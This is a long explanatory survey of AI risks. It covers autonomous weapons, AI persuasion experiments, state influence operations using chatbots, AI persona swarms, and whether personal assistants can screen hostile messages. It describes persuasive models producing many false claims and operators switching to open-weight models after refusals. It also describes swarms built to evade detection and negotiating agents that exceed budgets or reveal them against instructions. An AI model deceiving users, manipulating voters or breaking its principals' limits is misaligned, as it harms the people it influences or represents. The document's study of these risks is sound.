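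Lawyers make a similar point about *mens rea*, the guilty mind that most serious crimes require. A machine has none, so criminal law cannot deter it. *Warfare* contains the obvious reply that an operator chose to use the weapon and is a better candidate for blame than the tool. International humanitarian law already applies to every weapon, and defenders of existing law argue that a commander who releases a drone without good reason to expect it to comply has already done wrong, so no new treaty is needed to establish this.

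This reply is strong when the commander was reckless. It is weaker when everyone was careful and the machine did something nobody expected, because blaming the operator may then be unfair. But ordinary weapons leave the same gap in responsibility. No court convicted anyone for shooting down Iran Air Flight 655, although a person gave the order, and the United States eventually paid compensation to the victims' families. A government can also compensate the victims of its autonomous weapons.

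The remaining objection is that it is immoral to kill people whom no human has looked at and decided to kill. Scharre, who served as a sniper in Afghanistan, says that watching a possible target through his scope shaped his belief in human judgement. Better liability rules would not answer this objection. It will not persuade someone who thinks only the number of deaths matters, and that disagreement is about ethics more than AI.

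More recently, Sparrow has also raised concerns about systems that keep a person involved. Jacobin's interview with him, *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), is about AI that already directs weapons with minimal human oversight. With these systems, as with Lavender, someone who approved the attack can be identified in law, however little that person knew about the target.

### Wars that cost the attacker fewer lives

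The 2015 letter also argues that replacing soldiers with machines reduces the owner's casualties but lowers the threshold for going to war. Simmons-Edler and colleagues develop the second point. They assume, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons obey the laws of war and kill no more civilians than soldiers do. They call this assumption optimistic, but it lets them show that better software would not solve the problem. The more capable the weapons, the fewer soldiers an attacker needs to risk, and the easier it becomes for its leaders to go to war.

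When a country uses autonomous weapons against a much weaker one, few of its soldiers die, so its voters have less reason to object. The weaker side may respond with terrorism or assassination, because it can no longer put pressure on the attacker by killing soldiers. Fewer people on the battlefield also means fewer witnesses to war crimes. Two strong countries might start with small clashes between machines, which could then escalate. Additional wars could therefore cancel out the lives saved in each war. If the weapons halved the deaths per war but tripled the number of wars, total deaths would rise by half.

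Scharre could "see arguments on either side" on whether AI makes war more likely. Leaders may start wars because they overrate their AI, or because comparing two swarms' software is harder than counting tanks. But AI can also help countries see an attack coming, which makes attacking less rewarding. He says drones seem to have made the front in Ukraine more static, since neither army can gather troops for an assault without the other seeing them.

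His own example of better warning is less reassuring. American intelligence saw Russia preparing to invade Ukraine in 2022 and the United States warned publicly, but Russia invaded anyway. It then kept fighting despite enormous casualties, so the deaths of soldiers do not restrain every government. The argument that they do fits democracies better, but even there remotely piloted drones had much of the same effect before autonomy. They already put no pilot at risk, and the United States has used them for years in countries where it did not want to send an army. Autonomy would extend this to larger wars, because the attacker would no longer need a pilot for every aircraft or a working radio link.

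Simmons-Edler and colleagues therefore want armies to keep a significant human presence wherever they use autonomous weapons. The proposal is uncomfortable because it asks a government to leave its own soldiers in danger partly so that it will hesitate. A government that trusts its own judgment, or is defending its territory, is unlikely to agree.

### Armies that cannot refuse

Dictators need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. In Romania in December 1989, the army changed sides during the uprising and the regime fell within days. Amodei worries that fully autonomous weapons would remove this check. He imagines millions or billions of armed drones, controlled by powerful AI, that could defeat any army in the world and suppress dissent at home by following every citizen. His main fear is too few "fingers on the button", with one person or a handful able to run a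 drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026) reports that he gave this warning in March 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

One objection is that dictators have rarely run short of willing soldiers. In 1989, for example, the Chinese army fired on protesters in Beijing, although at least one general refused to take part. A drone army would also need people to build, charge and repair it, and they could go on strike or sabotage it. Amodei's scenario assumes AI that is far more capable than the AI in today's drones and can speed up both the design and the manufacture of weapons. Without such AI, a ruler with a drone army would need the cooperation of fewer people, but still many.

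Amodei also considers the reply that LeCun gave Fridman, that defensive AI will keep pace. He agrees that drones can fight drones, but only if the defender has AI of comparable power. He fears that the leader in AI could use it to build the next generation faster and extend its lead, whereas LeCun expects breakthroughs to spread quickly. Even if power were balanced between states, Amodei argues, each government could still repress its own population, "since the populations don't have powerful AI to defend themselves". This is a serious problem for the hope that giving enough people AI will protect them from AI, because even an excellent assistant can't defend a citizen against an armed drone.

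He writes that democracies need the tools to defeat autocracies, and that drones have been key to defending Ukraine and would probably be key to defending Taiwan. He wants democracies to proceed with autonomous weapons, but with great caution and perhaps with oversight from branches of government other than the executive. He would treat some offensive uses as crimes against humanity. His position is hard to carry out because a drone that can find enemy soldiers can also find protesters, and the government using the drones would also control the law or software setting that restricts their use against protesters.

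### The cost to AI research

The 2015 signatories also feared for their own field. They wrote that most AI researchers have no interest in building weapons and do not want others to tarnish AI by doing so, since a public backlash could deprive society of AI's benefits. Bengio gave a similar reason for supporting the 2017 letter.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that if autonomous weapons become central to national defence, machine learning will become a defence technology, and governments will want to control who studies it and what they publish. Their examples include American visa bans on some Chinese researchers and the pressure on Chinese universities to work on weapons. They also cite Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who founded China's rocket programme after the United States expelled him early in the Cold War.

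Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that chip controls would do harm without stopping the weapons. The computer that runs a V-Bat, an American drone that can fly in swarms, performs about 100 trillion operations a second. In 2023, US export controls on chips started at 4,800 trillion, a threshold 48 times as high. The necessary code is public, and engineers all over the world can adapt it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would rather have governments protect military datasets and finished targeting models, which are harder to replace. Gupta and Reddie, writing from a security policy perspective, take a similar view of chip controls and warn that they do not affect small, specialised weapons.

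A sceptic could answer that governments have other reasons to restrict AI research and would do so even without autonomous weapons. Russell now wants a restriction that open-source developers would hate. According to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), he said that open-weight models could within a year be as dangerous as weapons in billions of hands, because users could remove the safeguards and make biological weapons. He suggested building an unremovable lock into chips. LeCun takes the other side and, The Decoder reports, accuses Anthropic of exaggerating risks to get rules that would mainly hurt open models.

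Russell and LeCun both signed the 2015 letter, but they disagree about how open AI should be. Simmons-Edler and colleagues share Russell's opposition to autonomous weapons and LeCun's opposition to restricting general research. These positions are compatible because a government can ban a weapon without banning the mathematics it uses. Enforcing such a ban is harder, because code that finds pedestrians in video is useful for both cars and drones.

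### Whether a ban is still feasible

Scharre considers a total ban unrealistic, because armies have too much to gain. "I think the ultimate arbiter is what works on the battlefield," he told Rodriguez. The 2015 signatories compared their proposal to the bans on chemical and biological weapons and on blinding lasers. Those bans are encouraging, but armies could give up blinding lasers more easily than drones that keep working when the enemy jams their radios.

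Another common objection is that the worst governments would ignore a ban. An article in The Conversation answered it on the day the letter came out. A ban that some states break could still help by keeping arms companies from selling the weapons openly, which would make them scarcer and more expensive for terrorists. It would do less to protect a country whose neighbour had secretly built them.

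Simmons-Edler and colleagues would ideally ban any weapon that decides to kill without direct human involvement at the moment of firing. But they wrote in 2024 that the time to discuss full bans seemed "increasingly in the past", because the major powers had already committed to autonomous weapons. In his statement of November 2026, Tegmark still urged frustrated governments to pursue binding rules outside the CCW, arguing that disarmament has succeeded in tense times before.

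The other well-known signatories have said less about autonomous weapons lately. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which does not cover them. *Unul din „nașii AI” afirmă că războiul din Ucraina l-a făcut să...* (Jucan, 2026) reports that Hinton said in June 2026 that Russia's war against Ukraine had changed his mind about military uses of AI.

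## Hostile persuasion by AI systems

An AI system can do harm through persuasion only if somebody reads its messages and then believes or does something different, whereas a drone can hurt people who ignore it. Hostile persuasion is harder to recognise than an armed attack because campaigners, advertisers and friends routinely try to change people's minds, mostly without doing harm. No weapons treaty covers it, since it involves no physical force.

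### When persuasion is hostile

Persuasion, in the broad sense that most experimenters use, is any attempt to change what people believe or do by communicating with them. Deception is a narrower term for trying to make someone believe what the deceiver thinks is false, and it doesn't require lying. For example, a salesman deceives a buyer if he truthfully says that a car has had only one owner but keeps quiet about the owner being a driving school. Manipulation is harder to define. The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum describe it as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person decides, such as loneliness or fear.

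Democracies depend on persuasion. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Argyle describes the ideal as citizens changing their opinions through the "unforced force of the better argument", a phrase from Jürgen Habermas. Hostile persuasion departs from this ideal by harming the people it influences, but people disagree about what counts as harm. Someone who thinks a candidate would be a disaster will think that anyone persuaded to support that candidate has been harmed. A more workable test is whether people would object if they learned who was trying to persuade them, why, and how. Even this test can fail, because someone whom a manipulator has completely won over may not object even after learning these facts.

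Suppose a political party puts a chatbot on its own website, under its own name, to defend its tax plan with claims that staff have checked. Some voters may later regret listening, but they knew the chatbot represented the party. This is ordinary campaigning as long as staff keep checking the claims, because a chatbot told only to be convincing may start making things up.

A foreign chatbot that uses only true facts is harder to classify as hostile. If it states openly which government runs it, it resembles a state broadcaster and readers can discount what it says, but real operators usually hide who they are. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes people in China, probably employees of a technology company that has provincial governments as clients, who posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity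 bills. They linked to genuine news stories. The false identity makes the campaign hostile, because a reader who accepted every fact in those stories could still object on learning who had written the post. If the facts were true and relevant, though, the harm to that reader was small. OpenAI needs data centres, so it has an interest in this debate, although it calls the debate legitimate.

The companion app is the clearest case of manipulation. People use such apps as a friend or partner and tell them things they would never tell a canvasser. The owner could instruct the app to nudge its users towards one political party, a remark at a time. Nearly all of them would object if they saw that instruction, even if every remark was true. If the app leans towards a party only because of its training data, and nobody intended this, there is no hostile actor, but the effect on the vote could be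 the same.

### How to train a persuader

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political questions with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. The experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025, and *Science* published them later that year. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group. A ten-point effect therefore means that the average rating was ten points higher than the control group's, not that one person in ten changed sides.

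To train the models to persuade, the researchers first collected 56,283 conversations and recorded how much each participant's opinion changed. They used this data to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind at that point in a conversation. For each reply, the persuading model drafted at least 12 candidates, and the software sent the one that the reward model scored highest.

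This added 2.3 points to the effect of open-weight models. It raised a small version of Meta's Llama, with eight billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. The researchers also tried the simpler method of training models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive earlier dialogues, but found no significant gain.

A model of that size can run on a laptop, so a propagandist could train one without any AI company's knowledge. The training data are harder to get, because the researchers needed tens of thousands of conversations with people who honestly reported their opinions before and after each one, and a covert operator can rarely survey its targets.

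The size of the model mattered less than its training. The researchers estimated that ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points, while two releases of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which summarises experiments by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports that more capable models persuaded better and that weaker ones often hardened the opinion they were supposed to change. The two results are compatible because a model's general capability also depends on its training after the first stage.

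### More claims, and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared eight persuasive strategies. Models were most persuasive when told to give facts and evidence, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Two techniques that campaigners value did worse than that basic instruction: recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's own experiences. On average, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

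Many of those claims were false. The researchers rated 81% of the claims across all conversations as accurate, but the figure was lower in the most persuasive conditions. When GPT-4o's March 2025 release was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. In these conditions, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation and got 30% of them wrong, which is six or seven false claims, compared with roughly one in the average condition.

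The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A campaign therefore gains nothing by asking a model for false claims, but may get them anyway if it asks for as many facts as possible.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in experiments on real elections. Participants had short conversations with a model randomly assigned to argue for one of the two leading candidates. About 2,300 Americans took part before the 2024 presidential election. The model that favoured Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved Harris's supporters about one and a half points towards him. In Canada and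 Poland in 2025, opposition voters moved by about ten points. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

Arguments about policy worked better than arguments about the candidates' personalities. Nature Asia (2025) reports that in all three countries, the models that supported the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told every model to be truthful. So if two rival campaigns told the same model to be truthful, one campaign's voters could still hear more inaccurate claims than the other's.

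### Tailoring the message

Many people fear that AI will identify each person's weak points and tailor its messages to them. The best-known evidence comes from a 900-participant experiment that Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. Participants held short online debates with GPT-4 or another person, and some opponents received facts about them such as age, education and political affiliation. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the main findings, that GPT-4 with this information had a success rate of 64.4% and 81.2% higher odds of persuasion than a human opponent without it.

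Odds of 1.812 to 1 are equivalent to a probability of 64.4% (1.812 / 2.812). This is the share of comparisons, excluding ties, that GPT-4 won over a human opponent, not the share of people whose minds it changed. The margin of error was wide, from 26% to 161% higher odds. The study did not test whether the winning arguments were true.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of tailoring arguments on a far larger sample and found an average gain of 0.4 points, never more than one. Theirs is the better estimate for political arguments between strangers. Both experiments used the kind of personal details found on a form. A companion app with access to a year of someone's private messages would have much more information, and neither experiment tested one.

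Conversation makes AI models more persuasive than tailoring does. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive when it could answer a person's replies than when the person read a 200-word message it had written, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. Conversation also involves some tailoring, because people state their objections and the model can respond to each one.

### AI against paid human persuaders

Earlier comparisons between AI and human persuaders gave conflicting results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation to context. Some comparisons also tested AI and humans under different conditions. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots were more persuasive than human advocates on immigration, but the humans appeared in 30-to-60-second videos while the chatbots could hold a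 conversation.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025; Philipp Schoenegger was lead author of the first version) ran a fairer test by letting the humans converse too and offering them a bonus for persuading. About 1,200 Americans took a quiz for money while a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into a particular answer, sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Claude succeeded about eight percentage points more often than the human persuaders. Its persuasion towards wrong answers did measurable harm, because the people it misled scored worse and earned less. Because the researchers chose which answers were false, the experiment cannot show whether better persuaders lie more.

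*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tests AI against the strongest human opponents so far and covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them to prepare, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any moment in their old conversations, but the AI still beat them by about four points. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

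The AI's lead over the coached debaters came from its speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater needed about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and limited it to messages of human length, its lead disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The result does not show how AI would do by telephone or on a doorstep, where nobody can take in 37 claims in a few minutes.

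Accuracy again mattered little to the audience. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. But some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others much less accurate, so a persuasive model need not be unusually dishonest. Its honesty depends largely on the people who train and instruct it.

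The same researchers also tested whether AI can change what people do. They had either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional fundraisers ask people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the fundraisers' firm had worked for seven years. Compared with a control group, the fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude by about 21 pence.

### Reasons to doubt the effect on real audiences

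The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid. Those in the 2026 study talked about policy for a median of 14 minutes, which few voters would do with a stranger's chatbot outside a study. In the election experiments, people also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which could have made them more wary than a real audience, or more cooperative.

The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither Claude nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

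The effect on an electorate depends heavily on how many voters have such a conversation and how quickly its influence fades. If one voter in a hundred had one, the electorate's average opinion would move by about 0.13 points that day, and some months later it would be about 0.02 points from where it started. Shifts this small could matter only in an extremely close vote, and only if the other side did nothing.

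The sceptics' case is weaker when the persuader already has an audience. Participants in the 2025 experiments could collect their fee after two exchanges, yet they stayed for seven on average. The small effect that lasted for months is also hard to explain as participants telling researchers what the researchers wanted to hear. People already discuss politics with chatbots, so a company that runs one doesn't have to lure them into a conversation, as an outside propagandist would, and it could repeat the argument before the effect wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore point out that power could go to the suppliers of persuasive AI, who decide which positions their models will argue for.

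### What state and commercial operators have done

OpenAI's reports on the accounts it bans are the most detailed public record of hostile persuasion with AI. One of them, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, soon to be Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

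According to the user's reports, 300 people in one province worked on such operations, which used thousands of accounts and ran Chinese open-weight models on their own computers. The campaign could therefore continue even when one company's model refused to help. It drew little public attention. The YouTube videos that OpenAI's investigators found had at most four views, and the cartoons had at most 108. The user also reported that the platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

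Russian operators have used AI mainly to produce content for existing channels. One user linked to Rybar, a pro-war network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt. Investigators found six of them online. One tweet, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. Since the same model wrote both tweets from the same prompt, the difference in views is probably due mostly to the audience each account already had.

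Another operator in Russia had more success with newspapers. It used ChatGPT to write commentary articles on African politics, many of which appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin. He was supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen, but OpenAI could find no credible evidence that he exists. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a more elaborate fake, a research institute with an index of national "sovereignty" that rated Russia favourably. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from the institute's website, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. In this operation ChatGPT wrote only the social media posts, which few people saw, although some related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

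Other AI companies report similar uses. Google's threat intelligence group said in January 2025 that influence operators used its Gemini models mostly for research, translation and drafting, and that Iranian groups accounted for about three quarters of this use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a firm that ran more than a hundred fake accounts for paying clients. The firm used Claude both to write content and to decide when the accounts should engage with other people's posts. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) reports that these accounts reached tens of thousands of real ones. Anthropic thought the clients' messages looked like state propaganda but could not confirm who was paying. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) again lists influence operations among the abuses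 the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026.

Leaked documents give a rare inside view of such a business. Goldstein and Benson, of Vanderbilt University, found 399 pages from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, and published them as *The GoLaxy Documents*. According to Defense One (2025), the company had profiles of 117 members of the US Congress and about 2,000 other American figures, and had run campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) adds that GoLaxy used a DeepSeek model to create fake personas that adapt their writing to their audience.

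In an essay reprinted by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), Goldstein and Benson took the documents as proof that a new era of propaganda had begun. Ohlberg (2026) is more cautious. Her study of the Chinese industry that monitors and steers public opinion, *Outsourcing Influence*, reports that GoLaxy's known fake accounts were at an early stage, that people still ran most such systems in the industry, and that the company was short of money and struggled to create convincing Facebook users. Her account is probably closer to what GoLaxy could do in 2025, since a company's internal papers often describe what it hopes to sell. But she also expects language models to remove one of the industry's main handicaps abroad, its shortage of staff who write foreign languages well.

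The low view counts do not prove that influence operations are harmless. Investigators can count only the operations they catch, which may be the clumsier ones. Some operators also try to intimidate people rather than persuade them, and such a campaign can succeed by frightening one person. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* argues that likes and retweets are the wrong measure for the Chinese operations, because much of their work aims to frighten critics into silence. The law enforcement user described posting a fake obituary of one dissident, impersonating American immigration officials to warn another, and filing thousands of false complaints against a third. When OpenAI checked the third dissident's X account, it was under restrictions.

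The operations also used AI differently from the experimenters. They mostly posted short public comments, which are too short to contain 37 claims and seldom start a conversation. Readers can therefore infer little from the operations' poor results about what a chatbot could do in a long private conversation, or from the experiments about comments on X.

### Swarms of fake people

A propagandist who cannot hold a long conversation with each voter might instead surround voters with people who seem to agree with one another. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of such "AI swarms" in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in 2026. A swarm is a group of AI-controlled personas that keep a stable identity and memory and work towards a shared goal while varying what they write. They adapt to reactions as they happen, need little human supervision, and operate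 on several platforms. The paper's 22 authors include the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

Older networks of fake accounts repeatedly posted the same text, and platforms caught them by looking for accounts that behaved too much alike. AI agents with different personalities and posting habits would be harder to spot. They could join a fishing forum or a parents' group, chat about ordinary things for months, and only occasionally bring up politics. They could also compare reactions to many versions of a message, then all use the one that works.

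The main danger is false consensus. People reasonably give an opinion more weight when many others have reached it independently. Suppose each of ten strangers is right 60% of the time. If all ten independently reach the same opinion, their agreement should multiply the odds that they are right by 1.5 ten times over, or by about 58 in total. If one operator controls all ten, their agreement should multiply the odds by 1.5 at most, but a reader who thinks they are separate people will still apply the larger figure. This works even if no persona says anything false or is especially persuasive.

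Schroeder and colleagues call these harms conditional. They concede that Russia's operation on Twitter in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, since 1% of users saw 70% of its content. They think the cost and slowness of human staff limited that operation, and that AI could remove those limits. They also doubt that friendly swarms could just argue back, because posts that provoke anger or fear tend to spread further and honest groups will not impersonate people.

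No operation described so far fits their whole definition. The influence-for-hire operation that Anthropic reported comes closest, because software made decisions for a hundred personas. But people had set it up to serve paying clients, and Schroeder and colleagues imagine thousands of accounts. Maintaining identities may limit growth more than producing text does. To avoid detection, GoLaxy had each persona post from a single device with a stable internet address and keep to one time zone. Ohlberg notes that this takes more effort with every persona added.

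## Can a personal AI assistant protect its user?

Participants in the persuasion experiments had no assistant to screen the AI's messages. LeCun expects that in future each person will have an AI assistant that reads incoming messages first and discards hostile ones. If he is right, AI's ability to persuade humans will matter much less, because hostile messages will rarely reach them.

### LeCun's argument in five premises

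LeCun made his argument in conversation, a piece at a time. Put in order, it has five premises:

1. Everything that reaches a person digitally will pass through that person's AI assistant.
2. The assistant will be at least as capable as the attacker's system.
3. Advances in AI spread quickly, so no attacker gets far ahead.
4. An assistant that is as capable as the attacker's system can recognise hostile persuasion and block it.
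5. The assistant serves its user.

LeCun states the first three almost in these words. He more or less assumes the last two, but the argument fails without them. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he applied the argument to a rogue country whose AI tries to talk people into a civil war or electing a convenient ruler. He said that AI would "have to go past our AI systems", and that bad people are "not going to have superior technology to the good people".

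### What would pass through an assistant

In *Debating Technology*, a World Economic Forum transcript of a public discussion, LeCun predicts that AI assistants will mediate "all of our digital diet", and gives smart glasses with a built-in assistant as an example. Today's assistants mediate far less. Even an agent such as OpenAI's Dot can access only the accounts that its user connects to it.

The prediction is plausible for unsolicited messages. Email providers already filter spam automatically, and few people object because hardly anyone wants spam. An assistant could do the same for phone calls, texts and social media messages from strangers.

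However, people often choose to read propaganda, as Rybar's subscribers on Telegram do. An assistant that hid the channel from these subscribers would be censoring its own users, and most of them would probably switch it off or replace it. The assistant could add a warning instead, but the user would still read the message.

Messages from friends and relatives are also hard to filter. If a cousin forwards a false story, the assistant has to either hide the message or let the story through with the cousin's endorsement. Filtering a companion app would mean interrupting a conversation that the user chose to start and is enjoying. The comparison to a spam filter therefore fits scams and fake strangers better than it fits persuaders who already have an audience.

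### Cheap assistants and expensive models

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines the results of several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. According to the firm's *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), Meta's low-cost Muse Ember scored 36 in November 2026 and its larger Muse Wonder scored 44. The firm's page for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 lists a score of 65. The 29-point gap between Fable 5.2 and Muse Ember is wide on a scale where Meta's cheap and expensive models are 8 points apart. It doesn't mean that Fable 5.2 is nearly twice as capable, because index scores aren't proportional to capability.

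The gap matters because someone has to pay for the assistant. An assistant that reads 200 messages and web pages a day, averaging 1,000 tokens each, would cost two cents a day with Muse Ember at Meta's price of 10 cents per million tokens. At the $8 per million listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the same reading would cost $1.60 a day, or about $48 a month, more than twice the price of a $20 subscription. A provider could save money by having the cheap model read everything and pass only the doubtful messages to the better one, but an attacker would then only have to get past the cheap model.

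Muse Ember's main weakness is factual knowledge, which is a problem when a user asks it whether something is true. In one test it answered 21.1% of the questions correctly and declined to answer 64%. Declining is better than guessing, and an assistant can look things up, but then its answer depends on what it finds.

Companies try to ban propagandists from their best models, so many use open-weight models instead, as the Chinese operation against Sanae Takaichi did. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GLM-5.2* scores GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, at 34 and Fable 5.1 at 53. Someone who pays for a top assistant may therefore have a better model than the people trying to deceive them, and even Muse Ember is roughly level with GLM-5.2.

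This comfort does not apply to attackers who have their own frontier model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* mentions that Anthropic did not release its Claude Mythos 5 model to the public. Withholding a model keeps it from both criminals and ordinary citizens, but the developer's staff still have it, as does any government that obtains access by law or theft. LeCun's premise about equal capability looks reasonable for ordinary scammers but weakest for the powerful states in his own example.

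### What a weaker assistant costs its user

Researchers have measured how much users lose when their assistant is less capable than the other side's by having assistants bargain for users with opposed interests. The effects of bargaining are easier to measure than those of propaganda because each deal has a price, which shows who did better.

Anthropic ran the most lifelike of these experiments on its own staff. *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude interviewed 69 employees in December 2025 about what they wanted to buy and sell, and how the company gave each $100 to spend. Agents then haggled for the employees on Slack, a workplace chat system, without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

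In two of the three other versions of the market that Anthropic ran, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so a weaker agent cost its user roughly an eighth of the price. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

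The employees did not notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. By then they had seen the outcomes of all the markets, but not which model had represented them in each.

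These were colleagues trading unwanted belongings, and some told their agents to be nice. Anthropic also sells both models, so it gains if customers believe that a better one is worth paying for. But academic researchers found a similar pattern with other companies' models. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real products, including phones, cars and houses. Only the seller knew the wholesale price. The researchers treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared negotiations where both sides used it with ones where one side used a weaker model. Buyers with a weaker model paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with one took in 7% to 14% less.

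The weaker side lost in both roles, but by much more when it was selling. Zhu and colleagues found that the choice of seller model affected the outcome much more than the choice of buyer model. This is mildly reassuring for shoppers, although 2% is still a lot of money on a purchase as large as a house.

Some agents also broke their instructions. The small model Qwen2.5-7B agreed to prices above its user's budget in almost 12% of cases, compared with about 2% for GPT-4.1. Buyer agents were instructed not to reveal their budget unless necessary, but they often revealed it when the seller asked, and some then paid more than the shop's list price. Agents with generous budgets also bargained less hard. Users may therefore get a worse deal if they tell the assistant how much money is in the account.

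Ordinary software can prevent the worst of these mistakes. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulates bargaining between suppliers and buyers. The least capable group of models accepted contracts worse than no deal for their own side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with at most 0.6% for the more capable groups. The study recommends an automatic check on profit, and a programmer could write a similar check on a shopper's budget in a few lines. Nobody can write such a check for political persuasion, because no number measures whether a voter has ended up worse off.

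Factors other than capability also affect who wins. In the same study, a model's developer was a more reliable predictor of who would gain than the model's capability rank. The user's instruction about how patient to be had the strongest influence on how the two sides divided the gains. In Anthropic's market, by contrast, telling an agent to haggle hard had no clear effect, perhaps because an aggressive tone is different from a willingness to wait.

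*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that when one agent knew something the other didn't, the better-informed agent ended up with less of the gains. This happened with all five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and is the opposite of what standard economic theory predicts. The models may disclose too much or concede too readily when they know more, as Zhu's buyers did with their budgets. If so, an assistant that knows a great deal about its user could be worse at protecting that user from a stranger who asks the right questions.

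### How long a lead lasts

LeCun's premise about equal capability rests on his claim that advances spread fast, and the evidence broadly supports him. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between the top models was shrinking and that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had almost closed. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave its highest score, 66, to Claude Fable 5.1 and scored OpenAI's and xAI's best models at 61. A day later, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed GLM-5.3 at 60.

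Those scores call for caution because they come from an older version of the index than the November scores. On the newer version, Fable 5.1 is 19 points ahead of GLM-5.2. Some of that gap must be because GLM-5.2 is older than GLM-5.3. But a test that is too easy to separate the best models also makes them look more alike than they are, and a harder test can reveal the differences.

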